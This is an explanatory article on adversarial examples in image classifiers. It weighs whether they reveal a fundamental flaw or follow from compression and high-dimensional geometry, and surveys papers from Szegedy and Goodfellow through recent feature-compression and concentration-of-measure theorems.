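# Are adversarial examples a fatal flaw, or an expected result of compressing inputs into features?

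## What adversarial examples are and what the dispute is about

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model makes an error that a person would not. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that an image-recognition network classified as a panda with about 60% confidence. They added a faint, computed pattern, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The two photographs look the same to a person.

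Neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). People disagree about what adversarial examples show. Some take them as proof that neural networks are fundamentally broken. Others answer that any system that turns a high-dimensional input into a few learned features must fail on some inputs, that human vision does too, which is why we see optical illusions, and that there is no great cause for alarm.

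### Pictures, classifiers and perturbations

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection sorted into ten classes such as cats and trucks, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), every possible picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions.

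Almost all of those points look like television static. Natural photographs lie on or near a thin, lower-dimensional part of the cube, which researchers call the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the geometry of this manifold makes models vulnerable, though no explanation has won general agreement.

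A classifier is a function on this space, f: ℝⁿ → {1, …, k}, which takes n pixel values and returns one of k labels. To choose a label, a neural network computes features, which are quantities derived from the input. It learns these features in training rather than having programmers choose them. The function returns a label even for points where no label makes sense. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time. An odd region is a set of inputs that a model assigns to a class but people would not. Adversarial examples are the points in odd regions that lie very close to natural pictures. How close they lie depends on the margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes.

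Finding such points takes little more than the machinery of training. A network learns by gradient descent: for each training picture, a computer works out how the error would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's internal weights, then shifts the weights so that the error falls. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights held fixed and the pixels free. The result, the gradient with respect to the input, is the direction in image space along which the error grows fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line recipe,

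η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the error. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, which remain readable after so large a change, a single step of this kind made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

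Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes suffice by starting with a model much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·a·n, where a is the average size of a weight. For n = 150,528 and a shift of one brightness step in 255, the increase is about 590a, the same as changing 590 pixels of average weight from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, it typically changes the score by about 1.5a. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because such networks are easier to train.

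An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace the panda with a gibbon, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. They measure the change with a norm. The L2 norm is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets the attacker alter each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full 8 steps moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7, whereas two random points in the cube lie about 23 apart.

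Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly however the attacker changes them within the budget. Researchers can't test every possible change, so they run the strongest known attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs they have perturbed to fool it.

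### The discovery and the "deep flaws" exchange

Spammers had long slipped messages past learned filters by adding innocent words, but people were surprised in 2013 by how little an adversary had to change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x, a wrong label l and a classifier f, and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and x + r was still a valid picture. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a misclassified version that people could hardly tell from the original. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label altered versions of randomly selected photographs "ostrich".

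This was hard to explain as an effect of noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, but about half the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that people could barely read them.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made to fool one network can also fool another, an effect called transfer. In one test, images built to fool one small network raised the error rate of a network of a different size to 20.3%, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. The researchers concluded that such networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

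They thought these blind spots were rare pockets that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow and colleagues revised this view a year later. When they moved an image along the gradient-sign direction, the network kept misclassifying it over a wide, continuous range of ε, so the direction mattered more than the exact point. This would also explain much of the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, and a direction that fools one is likely to fool another.

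The popular discussion began before that revision. In *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), published on the data science news site KDnuggets, the student Ran Bi described the discovery as a possible deep flaw in all neural networks, worried about blind spots in security devices and banking systems, and wondered whether the human brain had them too. In another KDnuggets article, *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, objected to the alarmed press coverage. Lipton argued that the findings are shocking only to people who expect a network to have human-like cognition, and that nearly every learning method has the same weakness. In a logistic regression with thousands of inputs, for example, an attacker can flip the answer by pushing one input to an extreme value, and someone who watches only a few inputs may never notice. Lipton also doubted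 the practical danger, because an attacker would need access to the model, and a spammer is unlikely to see inside Google's filter.

Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, agreed with half of this and called adversarial examples "a recalcitrant problem". The weakness was not special to deep learning, and the researchers had fooled every kind of model they had tested. But Goodfellow rejected the point about access because adversarial examples transfer between models, so an attacker can train a substitute model, fool it, and use the same inputs against the real target. Goodfellow also rejected the comparison with the brain. If human brains made the same mistakes, the pictures made to fool machines would transfer to people as optical illusions, and they plainly did not. Later experiments, summarised in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, did find that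 subtle perturbations biased people's choices by 2 to 3%.

The best-known form of the comparison, however, comes from a post that Goodfellow co-wrote. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines". The simile is meant to help newcomers and does not imply that human and machine errors have a common cause. The same post presents adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem because they show that even simple algorithms can behave in ways their designers did not intend.

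### The two positions

The case for a fatal flaw is mainly about what networks learn, and it does not depend on anyone mounting an attack. High accuracy on test pictures normally counts as evidence that a network has learned what a panda is. If an invisible change makes it label the panda a gibbon, it must have learned something else that merely coincides with pandas in ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but fake elsewhere, and allowed that one might call the model families "intrinsically flawed". In Keras' *The limitations of deep learning*, François Chollet, who created that deep-learning library, cites adversarial examples as evidence that networks are brittle and perceive very differently from humans. In Portside's *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a reprint of a 2019 *Nature* feature,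 Chollet went further and said that this fundamental brittleness has no fix. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the charge beyond pictures. His *David beats Go-liath* treats a human player's win over a strong Go program as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they know to new situations.

The opposing case starts from how networks are trained. In a set of reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that training rewards a network for performing well on pictures like those in its training set. Even ten million pictures leave big gaps around each one, and training doesn't specify how the network should behave in those gaps. So the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Shalizi also recorded a colleague's suggestion that the effect may be generic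 in very high dimensions, where most of a body's volume lies close to its surface, so most points may lie close to some decision boundary.

A forum post, *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, adds an argument from biology. The eye reduces a three-dimensional world to a flat grid of activations, and the visual cortex reduces the grid to objects. This process relies on assumptions that hold in ordinary surroundings, and an illusion is a stimulus that breaks one of them. The post says these errors are "not necessarily" a bad thing, because some useful perceptions depend on the same assumptions and would be lost if every error were removed. For example, a viewer who saw only the flat page could not see depth in a stereogram.

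Shalizi and Chollet differ over the significance of adversarial examples, but they disagree less about the facts than the tone of the dispute suggests. Shalizi, who thought the behaviour unsurprising, also inferred from it that the human feature space is very different from the network's, which is close to what Chollet says.

### Three questions in one

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether anyone should have expected adversarial examples, whether anyone can remove them, and whether they matter.

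Metal fatigue shows that a flaw can be both expected and fatal. A part that easily bears a load once may crack after bearing it many thousands of times. Engineers have studied this since railway axles broke in the nineteenth century, and they can estimate how long a part will last. Yet in 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight after their pressure cabins failed from fatigue. Manufacturers have not found a way to eliminate fatigue, so airlines inspect and replace parts on a schedule. How much a crack matters depends on where it is, since one in a wing spar can kill everyone on board while one in a folding tray is a nuisance.

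The people in this dispute often address different questions. Lipton and Shalizi mostly explain why the errors are unsurprising, which leaves open whether better training could remove them. Goodfellow thought the errors could be explained and, in principle, fixed, since people classify the same pictures correctly. Chollet's claim is about whether they can be fixed. The "expected" position can also undermine its own reassuring conclusion. If compression or high dimension made adversarial examples unavoidable for every possible classifier, that would be the best available argument that no fix exists.

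Whether adversarial examples matter depends on the threat model, meaning what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Lipton's doubt about access to the model and Goodfellow's answer were both about the threat model. The appeal to optical illusions works only if a weakness that people share is tolerable. But pilots flying in cloud suffer illusions about which way is up, which are a known cause of fatal crashes, and they are trained to trust their instruments instead.

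## What reducing many dimensions to few features does and does not imply

The view that adversarial examples are only to be expected rests largely on an argument about compression. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, put forward a version of this argument and called fragility an "unavoidable consequence" of compression. Their example is a network for handwritten digits, which turns a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels into ten scores, one for each digit. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

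1. A classifier maps many dimensions to few.
2. Such a map is many-to-one, meaning that it sends many different inputs to the same output.
3. So each class contains inputs unlike any training example.
4. Some of these inputs lie very near natural ones.
5. So adversarial examples are inevitable.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for nearly every classifier, including a perfect one. Step 4 does not follow from them.

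### What follows from having few outputs

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which makes about 10^7,398 possible pictures. A classifier gives each picture one of ten labels, so at least one label must cover a tenth of them or more. This follows from counting alone and doesn't depend on dimensions. A person who sorts photographs into cats and trucks also puts many different pictures in each pile.

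Dimensions do matter for the ten scores from which a network picks its label, even though each score can take any value. If the scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, one can move a picture in at least 3,072 − 10 = 3,062 independent directions without changing any score. The set of all inputs that a map sends to the same output is a level set. Some level sets of a nonlinear network must also contain more than one point, because a theorem that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912 implies that no continuous map from a space to one of lower dimension gives every point its own output.

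The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 pictures, so almost every input that a classifier assigns to a class must be unlike any of them. A designer could add a "none of these" label for inputs such as television static, but most classifiers don't have one.

Whether a classifier makes mistakes near natural pictures depends on how far those pictures lie from the boundary between classes, which cannot be determined by counting dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a case with heavy compression and no adversarial examples. Their pictures measure 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. They trained a linear classifier, which reduces the 10,000 pixel values to a single score, on 5,000 pictures of each class. It learned to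 ignore the left half and add up the right. To change its decision, an attacker has to shift the 5,000 pixels on the right halfway from black to white, an L2 distance of about 35. After that change, the picture also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

So step 4 needs a further premise about where a classifier's boundaries lie. That premise could come from concentration of measure (in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible volume), the structure of natural data, or the way networks learn. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which reports experiments on pictures at several resolutions, does not settle which of these is the main source.

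### Invariance and sensitivity

Two opposite errors are easy to confuse. A classifier is excessively invariant if it gives the same output for inputs that differ in ways people consider important. It is excessively sensitive if it gives different outputs for inputs that people consider the same. A many-to-one map guarantees only invariance, so it does not guarantee errors like the panda misclassified as a gibbon, which is a case of excessive sensitivity.

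Human colour vision reduces many dimensions to three. Light has some amount of power at every visible wavelength, but most people have only three types of cone, the cells that detect colour. Each type adds up the light it absorbs and passes on a single number. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pure light at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, and a mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres that looks identical when the proportions are right. Colour scientists call such lights metamers. Later stages of vision cannot tell them apart because the difference is already lost in the cones. Screens use this effect to imitate the colours of a scene with only red, green and blue light.

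The loss causes little trouble in ordinary life. Morimoto and colleagues simulated 20,132 real surfaces, from leaves to dyes, under natural lighting they had measured. Of about 203 million pairs, only about 6 in 100,000 looked the same at one or more of 81 tilts. Changing the tilt separated 88.5% of the matching pairs outdoors and 81.5% indoors. For simulated viewers with two types of cone instead of three, the share of matching pairs was 14 to 21 times higher, so fewer dimensions did produce more matches. But having fewer dimensions doesn't make the eye sensitive to tiny changes. Each cone adds up light over a broad range of wavelengths, so a slight change in the spectrum changes the three responses only slightly.

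Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made metamers for neural networks. They built a network that turns the pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which the original picture can be computed exactly. It loses information only at the last step, where it uses some entries as class scores (1,000 for ImageNet) and leaves the rest unused. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test pictures, about as many as VGG19, a common network of the time (28.7%). The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the unused entries from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of pictures, and an approximate version worked on a standard network.

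The small number of scores was only part of the reason. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which trains a network to put enough information about the label into the scores, but not necessarily all of it. They added a penalty for any label information left in the ignored entries. On handwritten digits, swapping those entries then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

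In a harder test, each training picture contained a single added pixel whose position gave away the digit, but the test pictures did not. When the pixel was missing, the invertible network's error rate rose from 0% to 57% with ordinary training and to 35% with the penalty. The network produced ten scores in both cases, so the same degree of compression allowed quite different amounts of harmful invariance.

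Jacobsen and colleagues also explain how the two errors are related. Suppose a network labels a picture "truck" although people see a cat. The mistake looks like excessive invariance to someone who made the picture by altering a truck without changing the network's answer, and like excessive sensitivity to someone who made it by altering a cat. The picture is an adversarial example in the usual sense only if a natural picture of a cat lies within the perturbation budget, and a many-to-one map does not guarantee that.

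Experiments can also separate a network's invariances from its vulnerability to adversarial examples. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images called metamers for ten vision networks by adjusting noise until a network's internal activity matched its response to a natural picture. When they matched the activity at a late stage, people recognised the metamers at close to chance, while the networks classified them as well as the originals. How recognisable a network's metamers were to people did not track how vulnerable it was to adversarial examples.

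Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can also make it too invariant, so that it ignores changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not alter its answer. But some changes of that size turn one digit into another. On examples the researchers made by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, which is about chance.

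Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look to people. A measure that always ranked pictures of the same class as closer than pictures of different classes would avoid the trade-off. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Keeping one direction out of 3,072

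Compression can still produce excessive sensitivity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two pictures from different classes, a and b, are an L2 distance Δ apart in n dimensions. A nearest-point classifier gives any new picture the class of whichever of the two is closer. To flip its decision on a, an attacker has to move that picture halfway to b, a distance of Δ/2.

Now take a classifier that keeps only one number, the position of a picture along some direction u of length 1:

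s(x) = u · x.

It puts its threshold midway between s(a) and s(b), so it also gets both pictures right. This map never enlarges a perturbation. If an attacker adds δ, the score changes by u · δ, which is at most ‖δ‖ in size. But the map can shrink the gap between a and b. If θ is the angle between u and the line from a to b, the two scores differ by Δ|cos θ|, and an attacker who moves along u has to cover only

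margin = ½ Δ |cos θ|.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given line. The squared cosines of the angles between a line and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so cos²θ averages 1/n, and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n. With n = 3,072, the change needed to flip the decision is about 1/55 of what the nearest-point classifier would need. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, the fraction is about 1/388. If two of the smaller pictures are 20 apart, a change of 0.18 flips the decision instead of 10. Spread evenly, a change of 10 moves every pixel value by 46 of the 255 brightness steps, and a change of 0.18 moves each by less than one step.

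If u points straight from a to b, however, cos θ is 1 and the margin is the full Δ/2, even though this classifier also discards 3,071 of 3,072 dimensions. The random direction does badly because it discards almost all of the difference between the classes. Multiplying the scores by a thousand would not help, since it would increase the gap and the attacker's effect equally.

Tanay and Griffin made a similar objection to the linearity explanation. An attacker's effect on a weighted sum grows with the number of pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, but so does the sum itself. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200. Both had a 2.7% error rate, and the changes needed to fool them were about equally visible to people.

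A classifier can be accurate and still use a bad direction. A random direction would usually give poor accuracy on real data, because pictures within a class vary too. Suppose, though, that the classes differ along one axis, x₁, and natural pictures all lie near zero on another, x₂. A classifier with the score x₁ + t·x₂ is about equally accurate for any moderate t, but its margin is smaller by a factor of √(1 + t²). With t = 55, an attacker needs only about 1/55 of the change required at t = 0. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Test accuracy can't reveal it, because the test pictures hardly vary along x₂ either. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, turned the classifier back towards the line between the class averages and weakened the adversarial examples.

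### The feature-compression theorems

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that some networks must rely on a direction in which a small change flips the decision. Its simplest theorem concerns d training points in d dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A linear network gives each training point a score of exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With high probability, the points are all at least about √(2d) apart, so a nearest-point classifier tolerates any change to them of up to half that distance. The network's decision flips under some change of length at most C, a constant that does not grow with d. The network's margin is therefore smaller than the nearest-point classifier's by a factor of the order of √d.

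The condition on the scores causes this. For a class's score to be zero on the other d − 1 training points, its weights must be perpendicular to all of them. Those points span every dimension but one, so the network can use only the part of the correct point that lies along the remaining direction. That part typically has a length of about 1, while the whole point has a length of about √d, so an attacker can leave almost all the rest of the point unchanged.

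Gao and colleagues extended the result to 2^d training points. Each point is x = Az, where A is a random d × d matrix and z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, the last of which gives the label. The two classes are again separated by a distance on the order of √d, and a change of constant length again flips the classification of a linear network that scores the training points exactly +1 and −1. To get every point right, the weights must cancel the effect of the d − 1 irrelevant entries, which also cancels most of the effect of the relevant one.

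The theorem for nonlinear networks is weaker. It treats the class scores as approximately linear around a point. To imitate a nearby point of another class, an attacker then needs to reproduce only the part of the difference between the points that lies along the gradients of the two class scores. If the gradients point in random directions, this part is smaller than the full difference by a factor of order √d. But this assumes that a trained network's gradients have little to do with the real difference between classes, which is the point in dispute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a network that used the right direction would not be fragile.

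Their experiments give some support to the assumption. In small linear networks with d = 12, the theory predicted a margin that was on average 0.33 times the nearest-point classifier's, and they measured 0.36. For handwritten digits, they erased part of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the two pictures as the change that a good classifier should tolerate. In five examples, adversarial changes of 25% to 82% of that size were enough to fool the network, which is not a dramatic shortfall. On ImageNet, they paired four photographs of English springer spaniels with the closest available photographs of Afghan hounds. The half-distances were 80 to 99, but changes of length about 5.8, only about 6 to 7% of that, made the network classify the spaniels as hounds.

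That benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, because changing what people see in a photograph does not require blending it halfway into another. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of only 19, although the two studies may scale pixel values differently.

The ImageNet results also show that the gradient's direction alone does not determine how small a change can fool the network. In three of the four cases, the gradients were almost perpendicular to the line between the two photographs, with an average cosine of only 0.002 to 0.003. If the scores had changed equally fast everywhere, a change of about 0.5% of the benchmark would have been enough to fool the network. The change actually needed was at least ten times larger, apparently because the scores changed more slowly near the original photograph than further along the line.

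The full paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. A two-page version for another conference, AAAI, has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), which fits the evidence better. The theorems show that compression can cause fragility in certain linear networks, and the authors list more general data and networks as future work.

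Keeping less information does not necessarily make a network more fragile. *One Bit Matters* (2018) reports that as adversarial training made networks more robust, the estimated information in their last convolutional layer fell. It attributes adversarial vulnerability to redundant features. Networks can also store more features than a layer has dimensions, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this to adversarial examples.

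According to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), discarding features to prevent attacks makes a network less accurate, because the directions most open to attack are also the ones that contribute most to accuracy. *Trust but Verify* (2019) instead proposes recovering some of the lost information. A second model partly reconstructs an input from the classifier's output, and a mismatch with the actual input suggests an attack.

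### An argument from topology

Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, argued that reducing dimension can produce adversarial examples even when no information is lost. A one-to-one map from a space onto one of a different dimension cannot be continuous, so it must send some neighbouring points far apart. For example, numbering the pixels on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen row by row gives each pixel its own number, but a pixel and the one directly below it get numbers 1,920 apart.

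Badger argues that a trained classifier is "effectively" one-to-one because it gives every picture in its data set a different list of scores. Badger checked four data sets, after removing duplicates from one of them, and found no two pictures with identical scores. Since the classifier also reduces dimensions, Badger concludes that it must approximate a discontinuous function, and that adversarial examples occur where its output almost jumps.

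A classifier does not need to be one-to-one, and a good one gives the same answer for many different pictures of a cat. Badger accepts that classifiers are many-to-one over all possible inputs and relies on the finite data set instead. But a finite data set does not force a classifier's output to jump between nearby inputs. Projecting 50,000 different pictures onto a random direction gives them all different scores with probability 1, and the projection does not enlarge any perturbation.

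Badger's experiments give the theory mixed support. Badger compared how much a network's output moves after a small adversarial change and after a small random one. For autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, the difference was small when no layer was narrower than the input and grew as the narrowest layer shrank, which fits the theory. But the theory does not explain why a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, showed a very small difference before training and a large one afterwards, with the same layers. Badger attributed this to the training method.

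### What nonlinearity adds

A linear map stretches a given perturbation by the same amount wherever it occurs. A nonlinear map can be almost flat in one place and very steep in another, so a network may respond calmly to most changes and sharply to a few. Let g(x) be the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next-highest score. If g never changes by more than K per unit of distance, then

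margin ≥ g(x) / K.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. A network that reduces 150,528 numbers to one can have a large margin. The function sin(1000x) has a tiny margin even though it turns one number into one number, because its sign flips each time x changes by about 0.003.

A nonlinear map can also compress inputs harmlessly where a linear map would fail. Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether a network could tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point came from. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 10. No single direction separates them, because one surrounds the other, but a single number does, the distance from the centre. A threshold at 5.5 is 4.5 away from both spheres, which is half the gap between them and so the largest margin any classifier could have for both. The network classified every point correctly but had not learned this feature.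 The researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

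## Whether high dimension makes nearby errors unavoidable

Compression alone doesn't explain why odd regions would lie close to natural pictures, but high dimension might. An attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture at once, and distances and volumes behave very differently in 3,072 dimensions than in three. Some theorems on this subject cover one kind of network, and others cover every possible classifier. Nobody disputes the proofs, but it is still unclear whether their assumptions fit photographs.

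### Many small changes in a linear model

The first explanations of adversarial examples blamed nonlinearity. Perhaps deep networks bend so sharply between training pictures that wrong answers sit in the folds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. With 3,072 weights of +1 or −1 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the score of their linear model by

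3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7.

The attacker's advantage over chance is √n, or about 55.

If linearity causes these errors, very simple models should make them too. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per digit and picks the largest. It misclassified 99.9% of handwritten digits under the same attack that made a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with low confidence. Such models generalise poorly, however, and the researchers had trouble training deeper versions that resisted attack.

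Whether a shift of 96 is enough to change the classification depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose that pictures of two classes differ on average by 0.1 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores are then about 307 apart, so a typical picture lies 154 from the threshold and the attack fails. If the average difference is 0.05, the distance is 77 and the attack succeeds. Tanay and Griffin objected that the gap between the classes grows with the number of pixels, just as the attack's shift does. So the linear argument explains why an attacker does so much better than random noise, but not why natural pictures lie near a boundary.

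Goodfellow and colleagues did not think deep networks had to be vulnerable. A large enough deep network can keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. But ordinary training does not require the network to do this.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The linear argument has its firmest support in networks that nobody has trained. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), studied networks that alternate weighted sums with a step that replaces negative numbers by zero. They filled the weights with random numbers and treated the sign of the single output as the class. They proved that for any given input x of d numbers, other than zero, a small step along the gradient flips the sign with high probability. The step is small compared with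 the input:

‖step‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ C / √d,

where C depends on the depth of the network and the probability required, but not on d.

The proof shows that such a network behaves almost like a random linear function near x. If x has length √d, the output is usually no larger than some constant, and the gradient is at least as long as another constant. The gradient also hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the distance to the nearest sign change is roughly the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient. This distance stays about the same as d grows, while the length of x grows as √d.

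This result weakens two explanations of adversarial examples. An earlier theorem of this kind covered only networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, so the narrowing could have been the cause. Bartlett and colleagues allow layers to widen or narrow, although the network still outputs a single number. The result also shows that a network can be this sensitive before it has learned any features, so learning the wrong features cannot be the only cause.

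The result for random networks implies that a network usually starts out fragile and that training would have to remove the fragility. It does not show that feature learning is harmless. The labels a random network assigns mean nothing, so flipping one is not an error like mistaking a panda for a gibbon. Training also changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

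Even among random networks, high dimension does not guarantee adversarial examples. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the dimension d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which is useless but has no adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the vulnerability result to random convolutional networks, the type researchers long used most for images.

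### Concentration of measure

A second group of theorems is based on the shape of the space and applies to any classifier. On the Earth, the northern hemisphere plus a band south of the equator about 320 kilometres wide, or 0.05 of the Earth's radius, covers 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere plus a band of the same relative width covers more than 98% of the surface. This is an example of concentration of measure.

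The reason is the same one that makes a random direction almost perpendicular to any given line. On a sphere of radius 1, a point's height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√n, or 0.018 when n is 3,072, so almost every point lies close to the equator. In general, a hemisphere widened by a distance ε, measured along the surface, covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere.

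A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality extends this from hemispheres to regions of any shape. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when widened by a given distance. Suppose a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat". The other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point labelled "cat" is a short step from a point with another label, wherever the boundary lies.

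### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues designed a task where they could check this geometry exactly. One class consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin in 500 dimensions, and the other of all points at distance 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

They then attacked it by moving each point along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

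Their theorem ties the distance to the error rate. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With n = 500, this comes to about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one error in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. To keep errors as far away as possible, a classifier would gather them all in one cap around a pole, but in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit.

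The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. The decision boundary of a simple network with squared units is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. After training on one million points, well over half were outside it. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the effects of the out-of-range coefficients averaged out for a typical point.

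In another run, the researchers started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The usual training objective rewards average confidence, and here it moved the network away from a solution with no errors. High dimension explains why a tiny error rate was not enough for robustness, but it did not cause the errors.

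### Theorems about every classifier

The best-known inevitability theorem deals with pictures more directly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. They assumed that the classifier labels every point in the cube and gives a class no more than half of the volume. This is a mild condition, since at most one class can have more than half. They also assumed that the pictures of the class have a bounded density. Call its highest value U, where U = 1 means that the pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube. Then a random picture of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

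1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

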